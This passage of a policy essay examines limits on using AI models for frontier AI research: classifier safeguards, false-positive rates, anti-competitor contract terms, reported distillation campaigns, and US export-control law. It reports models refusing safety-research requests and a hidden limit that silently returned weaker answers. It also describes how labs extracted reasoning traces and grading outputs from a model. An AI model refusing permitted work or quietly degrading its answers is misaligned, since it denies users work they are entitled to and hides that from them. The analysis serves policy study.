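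Evaluators who keep their questions secret have another reason to hesitate to use Fable 5, because Anthropic stores the model's traffic. The Decoder reported that Anthropic can keep flagged policy violations for up to two years, and that Microsoft restricted its staff's use of the model because of the storage rule.

The visible version is much better for evaluators than the hidden one, which would have lowered some scores without any sign in the results. Each fallback probably also sacrifices less capability now that Opus 5 has replaced Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives Opus 5 a score of 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 60 for Fable 5 with fallback. In September, Artificial Analysis scored the newer Fable 5.1 at 66 and Opus 5 at 63, with fallback models producing about 4% of the output. But the index averages many kinds of work, so the gap could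 be wider on training infrastructure.

### Safety researchers

Much safety research consists of training models. To test whether removing dangerous material from the training data makes a model safer, for example, a researcher has to filter a large collection of text and pretrain at least two models, one with the material and one without. This requires building a pretraining pipeline, one of the three examples of restricted work in Anthropic's system card.

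*Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* reports that almost none of the author's friends in safety research could tell whether their work would trigger the hidden limit, so they were extremely hesitant to use Fable 5. This hesitation did harm even if the filter never acted on their requests. However, the account covers only one circle of friends over 24 hours. Visible flags have since removed most of the uncertainty, because a researcher can now try a request and see whether it is flagged.

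In section 6.3.4 of the same card, Anthropic reported testing whether its models refuse to help with safety research. It sent each model single requests for help with code that had a clear safety application. Mythos 5 refused least often and Fable 5 slightly more often, but both refused less often than every Claude model Anthropic had tested before. Anthropic does not give the number of requests.

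This result suggests that the models are willing to help, but it is weak evidence about the filter. Real projects run for hours and build up files and conversation history, all of which the classifiers read, and researchers don't always state a safety purpose. The limit was also still hidden when Anthropic published the result on 9 June. A hidden limit produces a weaker answer instead of a refusal, so a test that counts refusals would probably have missed it. Anthropic's list of later changes to the card does not mention a repeat of the test.

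Stating a safety purpose can make models less likely to help, according to a small 2025 test, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*. The task was to rewrite a harmful question as a safe one of the same length and technical level. Each of four models received the same 100 prompts three times, with fixed settings. Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave incomplete or poor answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task.

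One person tested one phrase on one task, using models that are now several generations old. Every prompt contained harmful material, which could make a model discount any stated excuse. Still, people who want to misuse a model can also claim to be safety researchers, so developers have good reason to give that claim little weight, in which case honest researchers gain little by explaining why they are asking.

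### Why an accurate filter can flag mostly permitted work

When restricted requests are rare, a filter that wrongly flags even a small share of permitted requests produces more false alarms than correct flags. This is the base-rate problem. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for any real filter.

Suppose users send one million requests, of which 100 are restricted. The classifier flags 95% of the restricted requests, or 95. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,900 permitted ones, or about 1,000. About 91% of the roughly 1,095 flags are mistakes, although the classifier judges about 99.9% of all requests correctly.

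In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are restricted, *s* the share of those that the classifier flags, and *f* the share of permitted requests that it flags by mistake, then

share of flags that are correct = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* = 0.0001 and *s* = 0.95, the result depends heavily on *f*:

| False positive rate (*f*) | Permitted requests flagged | Restricted requests flagged | Share of flags that are mistakes |
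|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 95 | 99% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 95 | 91% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 95 | 51% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 95 | 10% |

Anthropic originally estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Even if every affected request was for permitted work, the false positive rate would be only about 0.03%. The estimate therefore caps the share of traffic that the filter could wrongly affect, but it does not show what share of the flags were right, which is the main question.

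The classifier's mistakes could also fall mainly on one group of users. Suppose 10,000 of a million permitted requests come from people doing ordinary machine-learning research, and the classifier wrongly flags 5% of these and none of the others. Those 500 mistakes would be a false positive rate of only 0.05% across all permitted requests, but a researcher who sends 50 requests a day would have two or three flagged daily.

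### What the August change to the biology filter suggests

Anthropic has shown it can make a filter much more precise in about two months. It launched Fable 5 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions, because building a narrower one first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the overblocking had become a running joke among users and that some sessions had stopped in the middle of a task.

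On 7 August Anthropic announced a new version of the classifier, described in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the rules that separate allowed from restricted content, and added detailed exceptions for harmless uses. Experts inside and outside the company commented on the changes. Anthropic then produced new training data from the rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, meaning work that could be used for good or harm. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%.

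The improvement mainly helped patients, students and clinicians. Fable 5 still passed requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists and drug developers could not yet use Fable 5 for their work. The restrictions also covered questions that were very probably harmless but close to the restricted area, as a safety margin.

A similar change to the frontier filter would probably achieve less. The biology filter was so broad at first that many of its mistakes were easy to fix, whereas Anthropic describes the frontier filter as narrow. Questions about a blood test also look quite different from questions about modifying a virus, while small and large training runs share much of their code. Better rules might avoid blocking a student who is training a toy model but still block a university group that studies distributed training.

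Safeguards can also become less precise when a new model is more capable. In the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model was better at cybersecurity tasks. The updated safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, though they produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch.

### Verified access, appeals and published error rates

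Verified access means a developer checks who a researcher is and then relaxes the filter for that person. Anthropic already does this for life scientists and security teams, through the programmes described in its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. It also checks academics' credentials to give them cheaper subscriptions. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists*, the head of a research group at an academic or non-profit institution can qualify and then add the rest of the group. This plan lifts no filters, but it shows that checking thousands of research groups is practical.

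If verified researchers send 8,000 of the 10,000 machine-learning requests in the illustrative example, exempting them would cut the number of mistaken flags from 500 to 100. As long as none of the restricted requests came from their accounts, the filter would still flag 95 restricted requests, and about half of all flags would be correct instead of one in six.

Verification is harder to apply to AI research than to biology. A vetted biologist who develops a vaccine has not helped anyone build a weapon, at least not intentionally. But a vetted academic who publishes a better training method helps every frontier developer, including the careless ones, even if the academic means well. Verification works better for evaluators and many safety researchers. They usually produce a score or a finding about an existing model, so exempting them would do little to weaken the restriction.

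If Anthropic used the eligibility rules from its scientists' subscriptions, independent researchers and start-ups such as Prime Intellect would not qualify. Anthropic would also be deciding which of its critics and competitors count as legitimate researchers. An outside body could make those decisions, but it would need enough technical knowledge to judge the work and some protection from pressure by the company.

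Appeals would help people whose work triggers the filter repeatedly. A researcher who has one answer blocked will normally reword the question or accept the answer from Opus, because either is faster than a human review. But a group that trains small models every day could ask for a lasting correction to its account. The developer would have to decide such cases within days for appeals to be of much use, and explain its decisions without showing rivals exactly what the filter blocks.

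Published error rates would let outsiders judge how much of this is necessary. The 85% fall in biology fallbacks does not show how many of the remaining flags are mistakes. Anthropic could have people review a random sample of requests flagged by the frontier filter and publish the share flagged by mistake, broken down by type of organisation. It would not need to reveal the wording of any request.

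Outside researchers could do part of this now that the filter is visible. They could write a few hundred permitted requests, such as debugging a small training run or reproducing a published safety experiment, and count how many Anthropic's API refuses under the frontier category. Repeating the test on each new model would show whether the filter was wrongly refusing fewer requests from the people most likely to encounter it.

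## Bans on using a model to build competitors

Years before Anthropic began filtering requests about frontier model development, the large AI developers put a simpler restriction in their contracts, which forbids customers from using a model to build a rival to it. The classifier on Fable 5 is one way to enforce that rule, but developers more often find the accounts that break it and close them.

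### What the contracts forbid

Businesses that use Claude accept Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*. OpenAI has a similar agreement for businesses, dated May 2025. Google has several overlapping sets of terms, including those of Google Cloud (2025), the *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* for software developers, and the general terms that Google (2026) applies across its products.

| Terms | What customers may not do | Stated exceptions |
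|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, business | Build a competing product or service, including a competing AI model | Uses that Anthropic expressly approves |
| OpenAI, business | Use output to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products and services | Classifiers and similar tools kept in-house; fine-tuning OpenAI's own models |
| Google Cloud | Develop a similar or competing product; use output to create or improve models similar to Google's | Fine-tuning Google's own models; using the Vertex AI platform without Google's pretrained models |
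| Google, Gemini API | Develop models that compete with the service | None |
| Google, general | Use AI-generated content to develop machine-learning models, competing or not | None, but terms for a specific service take priority |

None of these terms defines "compete". Anthropic began by selling a chatbot and access to its models, but it now also sells a coding tool and plug-ins for finance and insurance. Each new product gives Anthropic more competitors. A start-up that built an insurance assistant on Claude could become a competitor without changing anything. The contract does not specify whether competition counts from the day the customer starts work or the day Anthropic enters the market.

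It is also unclear how much help from Claude would violate the terms. A company that asks Claude to fix one bug in its data-loading code has used Claude while building a model, but few people would say that Claude built it. The terms also do not specify whether a university competes with Anthropic by giving away an open-weight model.

Google Cloud's terms are broader in one respect, because they also forbid customers from using output to replace a Google model, "directly or indirectly". A retailer that trained a small model on Gemini's answers to cut its bills might break this rule even if it never sold the model.

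Anthropic tries to clear up some of this in its help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?*, which lets customers train tools for jobs such as sentiment analysis, summarisation and search, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended text generation. The page is inconsistent, so a careful customer would have to ask Anthropic what is allowed. It starts by forbidding customers to train any AI model without written permission, then permits models that don't compete. It also forbids "using Outputs as training targets", which is the normal way to train a sentiment classifier on Claude's labels.

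### How copying a model differs from getting its help

In distillation, a company trains its model on a stronger model's answers, or has the stronger model grade its own model's answers and uses the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Either way, the outputs go directly into training, and nobody at the company has to understand them.

Research help affects a new model indirectly, and none of Claude's text has to enter the training data. For example, an engineer might ask Claude why a training run keeps crashing and use the explanation to fix the software. The new model may then be finished sooner or work better, though it will not resemble Claude. In principle, it could become more capable than Claude.

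Contracts treat training a competing model on a model's outputs much like using the model's code and advice to build one. Anthropic forbids using its service to build a competitor, which covers both. OpenAI forbids using "Output" to do so, which probably also covers both, since code and advice are outputs too.

Copying is easier to detect because it usually leaves a pattern. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking Claude to act as an expert data analyst and provide insights backed by complete reasoning. Thousands of honest customers might send a similar prompt, but an innocent explanation becomes unlikely when hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations, all aimed at one narrow skill. The developer can detect this from the volume and repetition without judging whether any single request is acceptable.

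Requests from an engineer working on a training cluster are hard to detect because they vary, each depends on the last answer, and they look like other software work. One good answer might save the engineer a week. To find these requests, the model's developer has to read them and guess their purpose, which causes false positives. Small efforts to copy a model are also hard to detect, because one account could collect the thousand or so examples that are sometimes enough.

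### What Anthropic disclosed in February 2026

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying Claude through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought from Claude | Evidence Anthropic cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; rewrites of politically sensitive questions | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
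| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and tool use; coding; data analysis; operating a computer; vision | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the coordination of tools | Metadata, infrastructure and timing that fitted its product plans |

Anthropic attributed each campaign "with high confidence", partly by comparing internet addresses. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

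DeepSeek's share was under 1% of the total, but its requests show how copying works. In some, it asked Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer. This produces training data for a reasoning model, which learns more from worked solutions than from answers alone. In others, it used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked how to answer questions about dissidents and party leaders in ways that would satisfy a censor, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from such subjects.

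Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently valued the new model's answers much more than the older one's, which is some evidence that withholding the best model hinders copiers.

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so the laboratories bought it through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, and when Anthropic closed an account, another replaced it. Across all three campaigns, accounts averaged only about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a month or two. Anthropic therefore had to look for links between accounts. In DeepSeek's case, it found identical patterns of use,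 shared payment methods and coordinated timing.

The company responded in four ways:

- It built classifiers and "behavioral fingerprinting" systems to recognise copying and groups of coordinated accounts.
- It shared technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities.
- It tightened identity checks for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudulent accounts had used most.
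- It began developing changes to its products and models that would make outputs less useful for copying without making them worse for ordinary customers.

It did not announce a lawsuit, or any attempt to recover money from the three laboratories.

Anthropic published its counts and described its methods but didn't release the underlying records, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust. Anthropic argued that the laboratories' rapid progress depended "in significant part" on what they took from American models, and that this strengthened the case for export controls on chips, a policy it already supported. The count of sixteen million exchanges doesn't establish this dependence, because it measures traffic rather than how much the laboratories benefited. Testing the claim would require comparing models trained with and without Claude's outputs, which only the laboratories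 could do.

### OpenAI, Google and the US government

OpenAI had made a similar accusation on 12 February, in a memo to the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories' work and said it had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees. In written testimony to the committee, Yusuf Mahmood quotes the memo's description of "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" for extracting capabilities. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that Google warned about the cloning of its own models at about the same time. Three companies with different detection systems reported the same kind of activity within a month, which makes the general claim more believable, although all three would benefit commercially from action against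 cheap Chinese rivals.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded in April by publishing an investigation. According to ASIS International, it found that Chinese users had kept their access through resellers and overseas intermediaries even after American laboratories tightened their controls. On 22 April the committee advanced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the bill would require the government to assess extraction attacks and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them.

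The next day Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, issued a memorandum, NSTM-4. It committed the government to sharing intelligence about foreign copying campaigns with American AI companies and to exploring ways to hold the perpetrators accountable, according to The Next Web. Kratsios argued that copying lets foreign companies sell products that seem to match American ones on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and lets them remove security measures.

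A company that uses resellers to hide its identity can ignore a contract clause it never openly agreed to. Sanctions would address this weakness, since the company may find it harder to disregard a public sanctions listing that scares off banks, suppliers and foreign customers. The government would still depend heavily on AI developers to identify offenders, because the developers hold the records.

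### Whom a contract can reach

These bans work best against identifiable customers that have lawyers and a reason to stay on good terms with the provider. In 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, which OpenAI had been connecting to its internal tools through the API. Anthropic knew who the customer was and could end the access without going to court.

Cutting off access is the main remedy in all these contracts. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the rule. Google Cloud may do so on "any suspected violation". The customer loses the service before it can dispute the decision, so even a vague clause can strongly deter a business that depends on the model.

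Anthropic's business terms send disputes to arbitration, in San Francisco for most customers and in Dublin for European ones. The terms exclude lost profits and limit damages to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a competitor spent $2 million on Claude and saved $50 million in research costs, Anthropic could recover at most $2 million, though an arbitrator might refuse to apply the limit to deliberate fraud. OpenAI's agreement, by contrast, allows claims for lost profits when a customer breaks the restrictions, and lifts the limit on damages for wilful misconduct. Both companies can also ask a court to order the conduct to stop.

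None of this helps much against a laboratory that buys access under false names. Anthropic would have to show who was behind the accounts, win an award against the laboratory, and then persuade a court to enforce the award in a place where the laboratory has assets. A contract also binds only those who accept it, and someone who trains a model on Claude's answers found in a public dataset may never have accepted one.

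Property law is a weak substitute for contractual bans. Anthropic and OpenAI both give customers ownership of the outputs, but Anthropic does so only if the customer complies with its terms. A competitor that broke those terms to copy a model might therefore not own the outputs it collected. However, US copyright requires a human author and may not protect a model's outputs. Breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. Anthropic's word "illicit" leaves open whether copying by a competitor is illegal, although *License to Distill*, an analysis published by the investment firm Variant, takes the company's February announcement to mean in effect that it is.

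The bans therefore burden organizations that try to comply more than those that don't. A university or a start-up with a compliance department may abandon a permitted project because it can't tell whether the project counts as competing, but that uncertainty doesn't deter a laboratory already using thousands of false accounts.

### The charge that safety is a cover for monopoly

Dean Ball warned that Anthropic's hidden safeguard would strengthen the argument that AI companies use safety to excuse monopoly. These contracts were already part of that argument. They let a company sell a general-purpose research tool to everyone while forbidding the use that most threatens its business. The company also decides what counts as competition and can cut off a customer on suspicion alone.

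Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz predicted in April that soon only the companies that make the most powerful models would have access to them, and everyone else would get smaller, distilled versions. The Decoder adds that some developers suspect Anthropic of wanting to keep its best technology for its own products. Casado has an interest in the matter because he is an investor in and board member of the coding company Cursor. Cursor also illustrates the complaint, since it buys Anthropic's models and competes with Anthropic's Claude Code.

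Other critics thought Anthropic had no standing to object to copying. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the company had agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers after a judge found it had illegally downloaded millions of books. The comparison is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it does not show that copied models are safe.

A ban on using a model to build competitors can serve both safety and commercial purposes, and nobody has to decide which is the real reason for it. Anthropic gives both kinds of reason on its help page. Besides the loss of safeguards, it objects that it cannot monitor how people use copied models, and that customers who build rivals are using its investment against it.

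The clauses themselves are about competition, though. A rule written purely for safety would also stop a non-competitor from training something dangerous. In practice the two aims overlap a good deal, because the tools Anthropic permits, such as sentiment classifiers, are mostly harmless and don't threaten its sales, while a general-purpose chatbot could be both a rival and a danger. The aims conflict when a competitor is careful, since the clauses restrict it even though it may pose little danger. Anthropic can give such a company written permission, and the safety explanation would be much easier to believe if it did so on published safety criteria.

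### What competition law would ask

In the United States, a challenger would probably begin with section 2 of the Sherman Act, which bars a company from gaining or keeping a monopoly by excluding rivals instead of offering a better product. A court would first define the market and ask whether the developer has monopoly power in it. Such power would be hard to show today for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, since all three sell advanced models. Even a monopolist usually has no duty to help its competitors, as the Supreme Court held in *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004). *Aspen Skiing* (1985) provides a narrow exception for a monopolist that ends a profitable arrangement with a rival in order to harm it. A developer that cut off a large paying customer soon after launching a competing product would come closest to fitting this exception.

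Section 1 of the same act covers agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Similar terms at three companies do not prove an agreement, since each company has its own reasons to want them. Anthropic shares technical signs of fraud, but the companies would run a greater antitrust risk if they decided together which developers to serve.

European Union law raises similar questions under Articles 101 and 102 of its founding treaty, but is somewhat more favourable to a challenger. Article 102 prohibits a dominant company from abusing its position. In *Bronner* (1998), the Court of Justice set a demanding test for an outright refusal to supply: the product must be indispensable to the rival, and the refusal must be likely to eliminate the rival's competition and have no objective justification. Courts are more willing to examine unfair conditions on access that a company already sells, and a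 ban on building competitors looks more like a condition than a refusal. Under Article 101, courts can also consider the combined effect of similar contracts across a market. If every leading supplier forbids the same use, a newcomer can't avoid the ban by switching between them, although open-weight models might be an alternative.

A developer that defended such a ban on safety grounds would face unfavorable precedents in both the United States and Europe. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), American engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns told a European court that it had restricted the use of other companies' nails because they were unsafe. The court replied that dealing with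 dangerous products was the role of public authorities, and that a dominant company should not try to eliminate them on its own initiative. An AI developer could argue that no authority yet polices copied models. It would also need evidence of a specific danger, and a reason why a narrower rule, such as selling only to competitors that meet a published safety standard, would not be enough.

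## Export controls on know-how passed to foreign researchers

Governments restricted technical help to foreigners long before AI developers did, and export law applies to people whether or not they have signed a contract. In the United States, a professor who explains a controlled technique to a foreign student may need a licence, even if neither leaves the campus. But the rules exempt almost everything academics publish, including most university research on AI.

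### How an explanation becomes an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The State Department has separate rules for weapons.

The EAR define "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce, use, operate, install, maintain, repair, overhaul or refurbish an item. It can be a blueprint, a formula, a computer file or a conversation.

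According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, a "release" of technology or source code happens when a foreign person's inspection of an item reveals it, or when the person receives it in speech or writing. The bureau's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) adds that being able to open a file is not a release, and neither is seeing a machine without learning how to make it. If a hacker copies controlled files from a database, the hacker has caused the release, not the person who stored them.

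A deemed export is a release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. It counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The rule does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs directly, so a foreign student in Ohio can receive a working program without a deemed export, even if releasing its source code to them would need a licence.

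The regulations used to mention practical help explicitly. A glossary from the University of Washington preserves the older definition, in which technology took the form of "technical data" or "technical assistance". Technical assistance included instruction, skills training, working knowledge and consulting. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) also counted the application abroad of "personal knowledge or technical experience acquired in the United States" as a release. In 2016 BIS adopted a definition based on information alone. BIS also dropped the clause on personal knowledge, reasoning that the rules on inspection and on spoken or written exchanges already covered it.

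BIS also confirmed in 2016 that the EAR generally do not control services as such. The exceptions were certain work on missiles and on chemical or biological weapons, and servicing items involved in a violation. Since 2022 the rules have also restricted Americans' support for advanced chipmaking in China. Outside these exceptions, an engineer who repairs a foreign laboratory's training software needs a licence only if the work transfers controlled technology or software, however much time the repair saves the laboratory.

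### One laboratory's licensing questions

Suppose a computer engineering group at an American university is developing a faster way to train language models, and plans to publish the method and the code. A company lends the group an advanced measuring instrument, along with confidential files that explain how to build it. The group includes a Chinese citizen on a student visa, a Chinese citizen with a US green card, and an Iranian-born researcher who has since become a Canadian citizen. The professor has to work through these questions:

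1. **Who counts as a foreign person?** The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports* exempts US citizens, permanent residents and "protected individuals", such as refugees. The green-card holder therefore needs no licence. The Iranian-born researcher counts as Canadian.
2. **Is the information subject to the EAR?** The training method is not, because the group is free to publish it and intends to. The company's files are, because the company keeps them secret.
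3. **Does the information need a licence for that country?** The Commerce Control List sets out the items that BIS controls most closely, and the requirements vary by country. Information that is subject to the EAR but not on the list usually needs no licence, except for embargoed countries, restricted organisations and prohibited uses. Suppose the files are on the list and need a licence for China but not for Canada.
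4. **Would the student receive controlled technology?** According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)*, a foreign person in the United States may operate controlled equipment without a licence, but may need one to receive its technology or source code. The student on the visa can therefore take measurements but cannot read the design files.

Training the student on the instrument is harder to classify. SLAC's *Deemed Export*, guidance from a national laboratory in California, lists hands-on training as a possible release if it involves "use" technology for controlled equipment. BIS interprets "use" to mean operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing together, so a lesson only in operating the instrument would not meet the definition. But some entries on the control list name these activities separately, and under such an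 entry a lesson in repair alone could require a licence.

The professor can apply for a licence, keep the files away from the student, or ask the company for material it is willing to make public. Keeping the files away is hard in a small group that shares computers, meetings and unfinished drafts.

Meanwhile, the student can work on the training method without restriction. If the method made frontier models much cheaper to train, it could matter far more to a rival state than the instrument would.

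### Why published and fundamental research is exempt

Technology falls outside the EAR once it is published, meaning that someone has made it available to the public without restricting its further spread. Releasing it through a journal, a library, an open conference or a public website is enough. Drafts sent to co-authors and reviewers also qualify if the author intends to publish. Separate exclusions cover material taught in catalogue courses and information in open patents. Some encryption software stays controlled even after publication.

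During the 2016 revision, one commenter called posting on the internet a loophole, because the site could be obscure and the post brief. BIS kept the rule. A researcher can therefore end control over unclassified results by publishing them, provided no other restriction applies.

The exclusion for fundamental research applies before publication. It covers research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are ordinarily published and shared broadly, as long as the researchers have not accepted restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Both companies and universities can qualify.

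The exclusion covers a project's results but not controlled information that goes into it, so the company's files need separate treatment. A sponsor may briefly delay a paper to protect a patent, or check it for the sponsor's own secrets, but the project loses the exclusion if the sponsor has a general veto over publication. Berkeley Lab tells its staff that they also lose it if they accept limits on the citizenship of team members. A university that agrees to keep foreigners off a project as a precaution may therefore bring the project under export control.

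This policy dates from the Cold War. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation sponsored a National Academy of Sciences panel, chaired by Dale Corson, to study how American technology was reaching the Soviet Union. The panel found that a good deal of technology had reached the Soviets, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The Reagan administration cited the study in National Security Decision Directive 189, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Under the directive, the products of fundamental research were to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control over federally funded research, agencies were to use classification, and to decide whether to classify before they awarded the money.

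The directive allowed exceptions under "applicable U.S. Statutes". Physics Today called this a loophole and quoted a covering memorandum in which the national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, wrote that agencies could still control unclassified information under powers Congress had given them. BIS takes the same view. In 2016 it rejected a commenter's argument that classification was the only way the government could restrict research it had funded. The government has kept the power to narrow the exemption, though universities often treat the directive as a guarantee.

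Most academic AI research fits the exemption because researchers routinely post their papers and code online. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs* describes "a large segment of academic research" as fundamental. The exemption applies regardless of a result's importance, so a university could publish a method that halved the cost of training a frontier model, and laboratories everywhere could use it the next day. The same method, kept secret by a company, would be subject to the EAR, though sharing it with foreign researchers would require a licence only if a specific control applied.

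Anthropic's filter on frontier model development has no such exemption, so it can block an explanation that is already in a published paper.

### The conviction of J. Reece Roth

The best-known prosecution of an academic for sharing knowledge with foreign students was brought under the rules for weapons, not the EAR. The defendant, John Reece Roth, was a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee and an expert on plasma, or ionised gas. He consulted on a US Air Force project to steer small military drones with plasma devices instead of mechanical flaps. The contractor was Atmospheric Glow Technologies, co-founded by his former student Daniel Sherman.

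Roth wanted a Chinese doctoral student, Xin Dai, to work on the project. Sherman objected, and they agreed that an American student would handle the restricted data at the company while Dai did basic research at the university. Golden (2012), in *Why the Professor Went to Prison*, reports that this proved impractical and that the two students were soon sharing reports. The arrangement came to official attention when Roth complained to the university's export control officer that the company had refused his proposal to replace Dai with an Iranian student. The officer concluded that the data was export-controlled and warned Roth not to take any of it on an upcoming trip to China.

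According to the appeal court's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (Martin, 2011), Roth nevertheless carried a printed project report, a flash drive with more reports, and a laptop holding another restricted proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files in China, but taking them there was still an export. Roth also had Dai send a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account.

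In September 2008 a jury convicted Roth on all 17 counts: one of conspiracy, 15 of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one of wire fraud. Roth argued that the work was in the public domain and that the project had not yet reached the stage of fitting the devices to military aircraft. The appeal court held that the controls applied to every stage of a project meant for a military drone. It also held that the government had to prove Roth knew the conduct was unlawful, but not that Roth knew the items were on the official munitions list.

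The judge sentenced Roth to four years in prison. Physics Today's *Arms export law breaker to get prison sentence* (2009) reports that the judge thought Roth's actions could have harmed national security. The FBI later acknowledged that it did not know how China had used the information. Sherman pleaded guilty and served a year. The company also pleaded guilty and went bankrupt. The university, which had reported the problem, faced no charges.

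The evidence of Roth's intent was unusually strong, because he had signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls and had received explicit warnings. A professor who misjudged in good faith what counts as fundamental research would be much harder to convict.

### Licences, audits and the small number of cases

Employers apply for few deemed-export licences, and in the one year with clear figures, Commerce rejected almost no applications. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2002 that Commerce had approved 822 applications from companies and universities in fiscal year 2001 and rejected three. The rule may still have an effect, because employers may not apply for people they expect Commerce to reject, and a licence can come with conditions.

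GAO has examined universities several times. The Federation of American Scientists' *GAO Warns of Possible University Export Control Violations* (2006) noted that GAO's study that year had found no violations and no cases of university researchers misapplying the law. GAO still criticised the State and Commerce departments for not fully assessing the risk.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2020) reports that seven of the nine universities auditors visited had policies and practices broadly in line with official guidelines. Some had gaps in risk assessment, training, internal audits or compliance manuals. The auditors compared procedures with the guidelines, so the results don't show how much controlled technology had leaked. The nine universities were also not a representative sample.

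Enforcement agencies had done little to identify which universities posed the greatest risk. GAO's *Export Controls* (2022) found that Commerce did not analyze risk when deciding which universities to contact. The Department of Homeland Security had ranked about 150 universities, and the FBI gave its field offices similar guidance, but each relied on only one risk factor. The report also cited a 2006 assessment that a significant amount of protected technology was leaving the country each year after being released to foreign nationals in the United States.

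As of 2012, according to Golden, Roth was the only university professor or administrator the government had ever prosecuted under the Arms Export Control Act. But prosecutions are a poor measure of violations. The government relies on universities to report their own violations, and usually only warns them when they do. Conversations in a laboratory leave no record, and Roth's case surfaced partly because he complained to the compliance official. The small number of cases could therefore mean that most researchers obey the rule, that frequent violations go undetected, or that the rule rarely applies because most academic research is exempt.

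Even an accurate count of violations would not show how much the rules had slowed foreign laboratories, because that depends on what the laboratories learned, whether they could have learned it elsewhere, and whether they could use it.

### Practical skill in weapons design

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi drew on interviews with designers at American nuclear weapons laboratories to argue that documents and computer programs did not contain everything a designer needed. Designers also needed tacit knowledge, which is skill that people have not put into words and perhaps cannot. The programs only approximated what happens in an explosion, so designers had to judge when to trust the results and which changes to a tested design were safe. They learned to do this over years of working with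 experienced colleagues and seeing how tests turned out.

MacKenzie and Spinardi also pointed to later weapons programmes. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviets did not test their first bomb until August 1949. Britain had sent scientists to Los Alamos, but it did not test a bomb until October 1952, more than five years after ministers approved one in January 1947. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that each country partly reinvented the weapon, and that if everyone stopped designing and testing for long enough, the skill could die out and the weapon would to some extent be "uninvented".

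These delays are an imprecise measure of missing skill, because both countries also had to build reactors and produce plutonium. There is also counterevidence from the 1960s, when the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They took about three years to produce a design that the laboratory judged credible. Nobody built it, so the exercise tested calculation and design but not manufacture.

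If the argument also applies to frontier AI research, publishing a method reveals less than it seems to. A paper may describe a training method in full but omit the dozens of small decisions that kept the training run stable. A rival would then have to hire people with that experience or gain it through expensive failures.

### Whether a model can supply the missing skill

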